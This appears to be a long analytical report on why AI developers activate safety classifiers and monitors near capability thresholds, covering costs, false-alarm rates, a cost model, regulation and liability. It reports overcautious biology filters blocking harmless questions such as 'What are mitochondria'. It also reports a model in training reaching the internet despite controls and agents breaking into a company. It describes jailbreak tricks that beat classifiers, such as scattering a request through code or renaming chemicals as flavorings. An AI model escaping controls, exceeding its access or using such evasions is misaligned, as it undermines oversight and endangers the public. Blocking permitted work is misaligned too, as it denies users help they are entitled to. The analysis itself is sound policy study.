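On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI then stopped work again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The document also acknowledged that OpenAI's new requirements slow releases.

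The September pause responded to something a model had done, and OpenAI explained the delay of GPT-6.1 by its general safety standards. Neither decision followed from a new finding about a model's capabilities, so the company was evidently willing to pause even when no capability threshold was at stake. It could also decide when to end each pause, which makes a pause much easier to accept than a requirement that might take years to meet.

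By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed that all leading developers agree on limits they would not pass until they had sufficient safeguards. The proposal came in a post by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the post cites the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had an interest in stressing that disadvantage, since it was arguing for rules that would slow its rivals too.

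Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which OpenAI had found harder to do with Astra than with its predecessor. Developers would place their models on a common scale, partly by measuring how accurately each one predicts the next piece of text. A shared number would be harder to interpret generously than the "holistic judgment" OpenAI used to classify Astra as Critical, but it is only loosely related to what a model can do to a well-defended computer.

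## What activation costs compared with avoidance or further testing

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the Astra work it covers. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for a much narrower kind of content, added slightly more than that in early 2025, but Anthropic had cut the figure to about 1% a year later. Such a low computing cost would help explain why developers activate safeguards in doubtful cases, but Anthropic achieved it only after the first activations. Safeguards also have drawbacks beyond computing cost, and a developer has to weigh them all against the drawbacks of declaring the model clear or testing it further.

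### Computing power

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers four months before Claude Opus 4 launched. One classifier screens prompts, and the other can stop an answer mid-sentence. Both are language models, so running them takes extra computing power. The researchers made one pair from Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical weapons. The pair blocked over 95% of a large set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet.

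Part of that expense is duplicated work, because a separate classifier must process text that the main model has already processed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this with linear probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A probe is a simple formula that uses the values a model computes internally while reading text to estimate whether the text is harmful. The probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and required almost no extra computation. But the researchers had not yet tested the probes against attackers targeting them directly, so a company could not safely rely on them.

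Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran that test on probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In their final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a stronger classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. Attackers had beaten the previous system by scattering a request through computer code, or by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavorings. A classifier can spot such tricks more easily when it reads both the prompt and the answer.

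| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

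The saving in computing power is large and fairly certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final system's rate of serious vulnerabilities is calculated from a single case in about 198,000 attempts.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% overhead on Opus 4 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The refusal rate fell by about a third from the previous system in the table, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The company advertises an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% of January 2025.

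The 1% figure can't explain the decision of May 2025, because the version of the guards that achieved it did not yet exist. Anthropic then expected the guards to add "only moderate compute overhead". The overhead on Opus 4 may have been below 23.7%, because a guard of a given size adds proportionally less compute to a larger model, but Anthropic has not published the figure. It kept the guards off Claude Sonnet 4 that year, which suggests that the overhead still mattered. By December it was trying out the new system on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5. Low overhead therefore better explains why Anthropic kept the guards and could extend them to smaller models than why it first switched them on.

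### False alarms

Anthropic's researchers designed an early prototype to be as hard to break as possible, and it refused about 44% of all traffic, far too much for a commercial product. When Sharma and colleagues ran the improved chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With a broader set of rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method produced false alarms on about 1.74% of traffic.

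Such averages understate the burden on specialists, as they do for OpenAI's cyber monitors. A safeguard that interrupts one conversation in 2,000 overall may interrupt a virologist every day. The researchers found a more noticeable rise in refusals on harmless chemistry questions.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how much a broad safeguard can hinder users. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards, which also cover areas such as cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists fared much worse. Silicon Canals reports that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, the biology safeguard diverted the question "What are mitochondria". A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation,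 reported that it triggered in sessions where the only input was "Hello". According to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, the blocking became a running joke.

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the classifier that diverts biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut biology diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. This is a serious drawback for a company that regards biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to improve the world.

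Anthropic accepted this burden although it had judged even Mythos 5 without safeguards to be below CB-2, the threshold at which it plans to extend protections to more uses. Blocking most dual-use biology on Fable 5 is close to applying the planned CB-2 response early. These safeguards affected far more than a narrow class of requests, so the explanation that precautionary activation adds little burden has limits.

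Safeguards block some people who are trying to prevent the same harm as the developer. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist describes consulting ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek while designing a vaccine against Lassa fever, after Nigeria's government called for one. The scientist supports the safeguards but asks whether a model could recognize good intentions. Developers also have a commercial reason to ask this, because a blocked researcher can ask a competitor's model instead.

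Security researchers had the same problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) found dozens of reports of false alarms on the public GitHub page for OpenAI's coding tool.

Safeguards may also burden customers in ways that refusal rates don't measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which may deter a company with secrets to protect. Independent testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find which answers came from the weaker model. This extra work makes it harder for Anthropic to demonstrate how good its product is.

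### Money already spent

Developers have to design a safeguard, train it, test it against attacks and build it into their products before they can activate it. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in a prototype that refused 44% of user traffic. An estimated 183 took an active part, spending about 4,720 hours. The company paid them $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Its own staff must have cost far more, since the paper has more than 40 authors.

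Much of the staff time went on coordination. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to keep the protections on track. He also worries that the effort to prevent model weight theft led the company to neglect duller security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Such neglected work is hard to see in a budget.

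Some of this work continues after activation, because staff must judge requests for exemptions and investigate what the classifiers flag. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier flagged a request to write a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and it can look much like vaccine research, so staff have to examine these cases closely.

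By launch day, the developer can't recover what it spent building the safeguards, whether it activates them, declares the model clear of the trigger or orders more tests. Activating them just because the company has already paid for them would be the sunk-cost fallacy. The past spending still matters because the safeguards now exist, so the developer has to weigh only the cost of running them and doesn't have to delay the launch to build them.

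Developers activate safeguards partly because they have already paid to build them, but this doesn't explain why they built them early. One reason at Anthropic was pressure from its own policy. A developer may also build early because it fears a long delay later, or because it can reuse the same safeguard on many models. All of these motives make more sense for a company that expects to accept a trigger at some point than for one that plans to deny every trigger, since the latter would have much less use for the safeguards.

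Deactivating safeguards also has drawbacks for the developer. Karnofsky reports that when Anthropic's staff discuss loosening the safeguards, they often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report on them. A developer may formally be able to reverse activation, but it should expect the burden to continue with later models.

### The cost of certainty

A developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards can try to find out whether the model has the capability they may be needed for. This becomes harder near the capability threshold, where the answer matters most. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it observed that as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status". Settling the question then takes laboratory trials that last for months.

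The question about Opus 4 was still unresolved more than nine months after the activation, and Anthropic had replaced the model by then. A developer that pays for a trial therefore can't be sure the trial will settle the question, and may be selling a different model by the time it does.

If the developer holds the model back during the trial, the delay is likely to cost more than the trial itself. If computing takes up half of a model's revenue, a guard that adds 1% to computing costs uses 0.5% of revenue. A week's delay loses about 1.9% of a year's revenue, assuming customers don't make up for it later, so it would cost nearly four times as much as running the guard for a year. Even with the 23.7% overhead of January 2025, a year of guarding would cost about as much as six weeks of delay. This comparison leaves out false alarms and security, but if the trial lasts six months or more, those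 costs could be large and the guard would still cost less than the delay.

Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its broad biology guard on Fable 5. Waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the model's general release by "weeks or months", so the company launched early and accepted the false alarms. In the same launch, it also hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users to save time, and Willison (2026) quotes its apology for doing so. Visible safeguards take time to get right because they have to withstand people who probe them, while invisible ones let the company ship quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff".

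Activating safeguards can let a developer launch earlier than further testing would, but this doesn't explain why it would choose activation over avoidance. A developer that declares its model below the trigger can launch just as early, without safeguards that frustrate biologists. Choosing activation makes sense only if wrongly declaring the model below the trigger would have serious consequences for the developer.

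### A simple decision model

A small calculation shows how these costs interact. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability.
- *L* is the loss that the safeguards would prevent if it does.
- *C* is the cost of running the safeguards, including false alarms.
- *S* is the cost of waiting for safeguards that don't exist yet.
- *D* is the cost of a conclusive test, including any delay.
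- *R* is the net benefit that activation brings from outside, such as a better reputation.

If the developer declares the model clear, it loses nothing now but faces an expected loss of *pL*. If it activates the safeguards, it loses *C* + *S* − *R*. If it tests first, it loses *D* for certain and activates the safeguards only if the model turns out to have the capability, so its expected loss is *D* + *p*(*C* + *S* − *R*). None of these figures includes the money already spent on building safeguards.

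The following numbers are invented and have no particular unit. Let *p* = 0.1, *L* = 200, *C* = 5, *D* = 20 and *R* = 2.

| Option | Safeguards ready (*S* = 0) | Safeguards missing (*S* = 500) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare the model clear | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 20 |
| Activate | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 | 5 + 500 − 2 = 503 |
| Test first | 20 + 0.1 × 3 = 20.3 | 20 + 0.1 × 503 = 70.3 |

When the safeguards are ready, activating them costs by far the least, even though there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't need them. When they are missing, declaring the model clear costs the least. The evidence about the model and the harm it might do are the same in both columns. Activating the safeguards and clearing the model both cost 20 when *S* is 17, and above that, clearing the model costs less.

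Stronger evidence of danger raises the value of *S* at which clearing the model becomes cheaper than activation, but doesn't eliminate it. If the chance that the model is dangerous rises to one half, activation stays cheaper until *S* reaches 97. But with *S* at 500, clearing the model costs less even if the developer is certain that it is dangerous, because the expected loss is then 200 and activation costs 503. Anthropic's old requirements for its higher thresholds, which Karnofsky thought might mean pausing for years, are examples of such high safeguard costs. So is a High finding for gpt-oss, whose safeguards would have had to survive modification by anyone who downloaded the model.

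With these numbers, testing first never has the lowest cost. It can have the lowest cost at some value of *S* only if the test itself costs less than *p*(1 − *p*)*L*, which is 18 here. If the test cost only 5 and *S* were 30, testing first would cost 8.3, compared with 20 for clearing the model and 33 for activating. Low-cost, conclusive tests would therefore give developers a better option in some of the cases where they are tempted to avoid the trigger. Without such tests, a developer must either apply safeguards it may not need or clear a model it has doubts about.

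With the same numbers and *S* at 500, the cheapest option for a developer without safeguards is to clear the model for 20. A developer with safeguards ready can activate them for 3. Building them in advance therefore saves only 17 per model if the developer is willing to clear doubtful models. If it refuses to do so, its cheapest alternative is to test first for 70.3, and building in advance saves it 67.3. Heavy early spending on safeguards is thus some evidence that a company did not expect to avoid the trigger by clearing doubtful models. The evidence is weaker if the company can use the safeguards on many models, since even savings of 17 add up.

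Real tests are less reliable than the one in this calculation. If a test wrongly cleared 30% of dangerous models, the cost of testing first with safeguards ready would rise from 20.3 to about 26.2. An ambiguous result is worse still, because the developer has run the test and still faces the original choice. Both problems strengthen the case for activation when safeguards are ready, but neither strengthens the case for a long wait when they are missing.

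The calculation also treats the decision as a matter of financial cost, and some of the people involved may not see it that way. An engineer who believes that a model could help someone start a pandemic may refuse to sign an all-clear however much money it would save the company, and a company that depends on such people can't ignore them. But some safety staff do weigh risk against the burden on the business. Karnofsky wants policies to achieve "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", partly because he fears that very burdensome rules would produce a backlash against safety work.

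The most important omission is that most of *L* would fall on other people. A company whose model contributed to an epidemic might face lawsuits and lose customers, but the victims would bear nearly all the harm. If the company counted only a tenth of the loss as its own, its expected loss from clearing the model would fall from 20 to 2. Activation would still cost 3, so a purely selfish company would clear the model even if the safeguards were ready and cheap to run. It would choose activation only if it cared about harm to others or gained more from outside, with *R* above 3 instead of 2.

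## Reputation, regulation and legal exposure as reasons to activate

A purely selfish company would need some outside benefit before it activated its safeguards. Praise, influence over future laws or protection from lawsuits could each provide that benefit.

### Praise, trust and embarrassment

A company that activates safeguards to improve its reputation should publicize the decision and hope that people it cares about approve. OpenAI published its reasons for treating ChatGPT agent as High, and specialists approved. Teran put the High designation first in a list of practices she wanted other developers to copy. Officials and prospective safety staff may pay attention to a biosecurity nonprofit's approval, though few people would choose a chatbot because of it.

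The general press was less flattering. Five days after the launch, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) repeated another outlet's remark that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the label, so reporters had no such warning to cover. A precaution can therefore alarm the public even if it improves a company's standing with experts.

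Customers have mostly complained about safeguards. Programmers objected when OpenAI rerouted their GPT-5.3-Codex requests, and Claude Fable 5's refusal to discuss basic biology became a joke. Some corporate buyers may value a careful supplier, but there is little public evidence of this. Developers more plausibly activate safeguards to protect their reputation with staff. Anthropic employees had repeatedly told an outside critic that the company's policy bound it, so their own credibility could have suffered if executives had cleared a model on weak evidence.

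A company might also activate safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. GovAI argues that Anthropic's old pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate protections, which would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators' attention. A company with this motive would activate safeguards when its own policy requires them. The motive fits Claude Opus 4, which fell under a rule-out clause, better than ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI's framework had no such clause.

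Fear of embarrassment can also lead a company to avoid the trigger. If it can't meet its standard, it can avoid failing publicly by denying that the trigger was met or by rewriting the standard in advance. However, GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and thinks the company can regain that trust only by following through on the new policy.

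### Danger labels as advertising

A more cynical version of the reputation argument holds that companies use danger labels to advertise how powerful their models are. Semafor's short item shows how this could work. It reports that OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent comparable to humans on many projects, then that the model might help a novice create a virus. Altman's announcement that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to "hit" High is also consistent with this view, since the system card described the High designation only as a precaution. So is Anthropic's statement in an investor prospectus that its automated research threshold had been met.

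Developers often withheld the labels, though a company that wanted them for publicity would give them out generously. OpenAI placed o3, GPT-5.2-Codex and its open-weight models below High. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. Google disclosed Deep Think's biological alert in a model card but gave the model no formal status. When OpenAI did label gpt-5-thinking, it cited organizational readiness for future updates, a reason that would have little promotional value.

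Sales figures and share prices can't easily settle the matter, because companies introduced each label with a new model that customers might have wanted anyway. A better test would be to add a label to an existing product without changing anything else. On present evidence, the advertising motive explains some of executives' statements about the labels better than it explains which models received them.

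### Forestalling rules or shaping them

Economists have long studied why companies do more than the law demands. One well-known explanation is pre-emption, in which firms restrain themselves so that voters and campaigners won't push for stricter rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution.

The game has three stages. Firms first choose a level of voluntary pollution control. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organizing and lobbying for a law, which the firms would lobby to weaken. The firms then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. If *V* is the voluntary control, *M* the extra control that a law would bring, and *U* the consumers' benefit from control, consumers stay out of politics, in simplified form, when

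*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − the cost of organizing and lobbying.

Voluntary control raises the left side of this inequality faster than the right, so enough of it can keep consumers from campaigning. Suppose that a law would be worth 30 to the public if firms did nothing, and that each unit of voluntary control reduces this gain by half a unit. If campaigning costs 10, firms can prevent the campaign with 40 units of control. If it costs only 2, they need 56 units and may prefer to fight the law instead. If it costs more than 30, nobody will campaign, and firms need to do nothing. These numbers are invented, but in the model, firms also pre-empt the law when organizing is neither too easy nor too hard.

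In a 1998 working version, Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. These emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them. The researchers used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that emissions were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. They also showed that, under certain conditions, successful pre-emption leaves both firms and consumers better off than a political fight would.

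The model assumes that voluntary restraint is binding, for example because a firm has built it into its factories. AI safeguards are much easier to remove, and Anthropic described the protections on Claude Opus 4 as provisional. A legislator has little reason to drop a bill because of a safeguard that the company may withdraw next year. In the model, a company can also bind itself by tying its public image irrevocably to its restraint, which is closer to Anthropic's situation. Firms in the model can pre-empt regulation in more circumstances when they coordinate, but each AI developer decided on its own which safeguards to activate, and its rivals remained free to do less.

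The political timing also fits poorly with the idea that developers activate safeguards mainly out of fear of new federal rules. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). If that fear had been the main motive, developers should have become less cautious. Yet eight weeks later, OpenAI labeled GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and later that month Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections while complaining of an "anti-regulatory political climate". This evidence is not decisive, because state and European rules were still a threat.

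Innes and Sam (2008), in a study of voluntary pollution cuts, list several theories besides pre-emption. A firm may want stricter rules that raise its rivals' costs, or it may hope to avoid lawsuits, boycotts or frequent inspections. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) notes that public voluntary agreements are not uncommon even where the threat of regulation is weak.

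Anthropic has said it wanted to influence the law rather than prevent it, and it hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation. That largely happened. In the findings of Senate Bill 53, California's legislature describes published safety frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" and complains that not all developers report consistently. A law built on that practice imposes fewer new burdens on companies that already follow it than on those that don't, as the theory about rivals' costs predicts. This explains why a company would publish a framework and support the law, but not why it would treat a particular model as dangerous.

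### What the new rules reward and punish

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was the first of the three regimes. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), dated 12 July, describes it as just published. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying legal duties began on 2 August, and the Code is voluntary but the default way for companies to show that they comply with those duties.

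Those dates are close to that summer's activations. OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent High five days after the AI Frontiers article, and Google published its Deep Think results one day before the duties began. The drafters had been working for nine months, with feedback from the companies, so even Anthropic could have had the Code in mind in May. Yet these companies release models so often that a few were bound to appear near any important date. OpenAI had also started building its biological safeguards more than a year earlier.

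The text of the Code gives a better reason to connect the two. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. A company that signs must define measurable levels of risk based on what its models can do, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. That finding must include a safety margin to allow for tests that don't show everything a model can do, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users get around. The company must also justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. If it couldn't rule out unacceptable risk from a model, it would have trouble defending a lack of safeguards in that report, so the Code comes close to a rule-out standard.

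The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement critical because it stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code requires companies to confirm a safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. Anthropic edited its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It is unclear whether a signatory could still make such a late change, because the deadline appears under the heading on creating a framework, and amendments require only a change log and prompt notice to the AI Office.

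Companies must always have at least one defined level that the model has not reached. A company that declares its top level reached therefore has to write another, which slightly discourages it from making the declaration. Anthropic had dropped a similar promise about ASL-4 in March 2025.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after the summer's activations (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the bill had been pending since January. In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its approach "very light-touch" compared with a bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before. The committee wanted developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold. The final text, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead requires developers to summarize their risk assessments and the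 results. These summaries should also reveal inconclusive results, which a developer could have left out if it only had to report models that exceeded a threshold.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out nearly the same duties on frameworks, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

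| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Voluntary way to meet duties that began on 2 August 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Thresholds | Define measurable levels, including one not yet reached | Describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds | Describe the same in detail |
| The company's own framework | Implement it, check adherence at least yearly and log changes | Publish it, comply with it and justify material changes within 30 days | Same as SB 53 |
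| Doubtful test results | Add a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Publish a summary; no rule on what to do | Same as SB 53 |

Under the two state laws, a company may choose a rule-in standard, find that its model does not meet it, and still comply fully. A precautionary label carries more legal risk, as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. SB 53 makes an exception for a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company that honestly describes a doubtful label, but it does not excuse a failure to apply the required safeguards.

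SB 53 also makes it riskier for a company to dishonestly clear a model. Employees who assess the risk of serious incidents may report the company to the Attorney General, without being punished for it, if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger to the public. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell its directors about the reports at least once a quarter. An executive who wants to disregard a worrying test would have to consider whether the people who ran it will report it. This protection can't explain the activations of 2025, because it did not yet exist, but it could affect later ones.

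### Lawsuits and the written record

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, which could make a company count harm to others as its own loss. In a negligence claim, the most relevant kind, a victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused an injury, each with a probability above 50%, according to Lawfare. Courts decide whether there was a breach partly by weighing the foreseeable risk and the gravity of the harm against the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

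A developer's written record of doubt could help a victim's legal case. If a developer writes that it can't rule out a dangerous capability and then releases the model unprotected, the document suggests that the danger was foreseeable. If the developer already uses suitable classifiers on another model, that suggests the burden of adding them was light. A developer that activated its safeguards could use the same documents to show that it took care.

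In negligence cases, courts weigh factors close to three quantities in the decision model: the chance of danger, the size of the loss and the cost of the safeguards. With the model's numbers, safeguards that cost 5 would prevent an expected loss of 20, so leaving them off looks careless. But if the safeguards don't exist yet and waiting for them costs 500, the same weighing could favour a company that released without them. A court might reject that argument when many lives are at stake. Still, the threat of a negligence suit gives companies the most reason to activate safeguards when doing so already costs little.

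A company's own framework may also matter in a negligence suit. According to another Lawfare article, courts often treat the violation of a protective statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and also consider industry safety standards. A developer that broke its framework, and therefore SB 53, might face damages far above the $1 million penalty. Both state laws preserve claims under other laws, although New York's creates no new right for individuals to sue.

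Much of this is untested, and no court appears to have decided whether a developer is negligent if it releases a model without being able to rule out dangerous capabilities. Victims of an attack would also have to prove that the model helped cause it, even though the attacker chose to commit the crime and could have learned from many other sources. Fathom notes that many courts have applied negligence rules to apps and algorithms, but that the law is still changing. According to an abstract published by The ALI Adviser, negligence is flexible enough to cover open releases and poorly secured model weights. That would cover decisions like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in may settle some questions about foreseeable harm, but it concerns what OpenAI's agents did, not uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

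Liability can also encourage threshold avoidance. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that never runs a demanding test has no alarming result for a victim's lawyer to find. Ramakrishnan proposes a doctrine that would let some victims reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model's behavior closely resembled a deliberate wrong or crime. Companies would then gain less from having few test results on record, but the doctrine would not obviously help when a customer misused a model that worked as designed. Ball (2025) would instead protect developers from liability for customers' misuse if they opted into certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Under that plan, the certifier's rules would largely replace the fear of lawsuits as a reason for caution.

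Liability is a weak explanation for the precautions developers took in 2025, given what they published. OpenAI acknowledged that its unlabeled spring models had been close to High, and Anthropic published the virology scores on which Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded its rule-out limit. If any of these models had contributed to an attack, those statements would have helped the victims in court. A company concerned mainly with liability would probably have said less. Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible motive, among others, for OpenAI's caution with Astra in August 2026, a few weeks after its other models had broken into a real company.

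### Whether the developers copied each other

Within about ten weeks in 2025, Anthropic, then OpenAI, then Google applied biological safeguards to models that had not clearly been shown to need them. The timing suggests that the companies may have influenced each other. In February 2026, Anthropic said that some companies had introduced classifiers similar to its own.

Anthropic may have made activation easier for OpenAI by showing how to build the safeguards. It published its method early in 2025, but OpenAI was already working on its own two-stage filter. Anthropic adopted a similar design months after OpenAI launched its own. The companies may have borrowed from each other, or engineers working on the same problem may have reached the same answer separately.

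A company may also lose less business by activating its safeguards if its rivals have activated theirs. A biologist whom Claude refused in June 2025 could turn to ChatGPT, which then had weaker filters. After July, switching was less likely to help. If many customers switch after a refusal, the first company to activate loses the most business. No developer has published figures on how many users left after a refusal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

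One developer's decision most likely influenced the others by changing expectations. Once Anthropic launched a model under precautionary protections without disaster, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that such protections were impractical. But the developers' models were reaching similar scores at about the same time, and that alone could have produced three similar decisions. Google's decision also took a different form from its rivals', since it gave Deep Think no label. The order was different in cybersecurity, where OpenAI acted in February 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn.

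Developers may have less choice about copying each other's safeguards in future. The EU Code's introduction says that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk by less advanced means. One developer's new safeguard could then become the standard for the others. GovAI reports that Anthropic has also promised to try hard to match any competitor's more effective protections if it can do so at comparable cost.

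### Concern about harm

The people who made these decisions may have been trying to prevent a catastrophe. Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Boaz Barak at OpenAI both said publicly that an unprotected model might help someone make a biological weapon. Such statements are easy to make, so the companies' conduct is better evidence of their motives. Real concern should lead companies to act when no rule requires it, to put up with angry customers and to take precautions that bring them no publicity.

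All of these have happened. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its policy had no cyberattack threshold, and it blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 although it had found that the model was below CB-2 even without safeguards. OpenAI put early safeguards on o3 without giving the model a label. But each case has another possible explanation. Anthropic introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest software buyers, its crude biology filter let it launch Fable 5 sooner, and OpenAI could use o3 to practise applying safeguards.

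Concern about harm is hard to separate from reputational, regulatory and legal motives because concerned people often use those outside pressures to reduce the risk. Someone who feared a pandemic would want the pressures that Anthropic hoped its policy would put on staff, competitors and legislators, including the ones that now bind the company. When Anthropic later follows its own rule-out clause, it looks like it is merely complying, even if the people who wrote the clause did so because they feared for the public.

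Concern also doesn't reliably predict that a company will stop work when safeguards are missing. A worried executive could sincerely accept Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally, and so could one who mainly wanted to keep selling. Both would continue, so it is hard to tell them apart by what they do at the higher thresholds.

A precaution would be more revealing if no policy or law required it, few outsiders noticed it and it had some downside for the company. Google's decision to keep its biological safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, mentioned in a technical report, comes close. But because the safeguards already existed, the decision shows only that Google valued the extra protection more than a small running cost.
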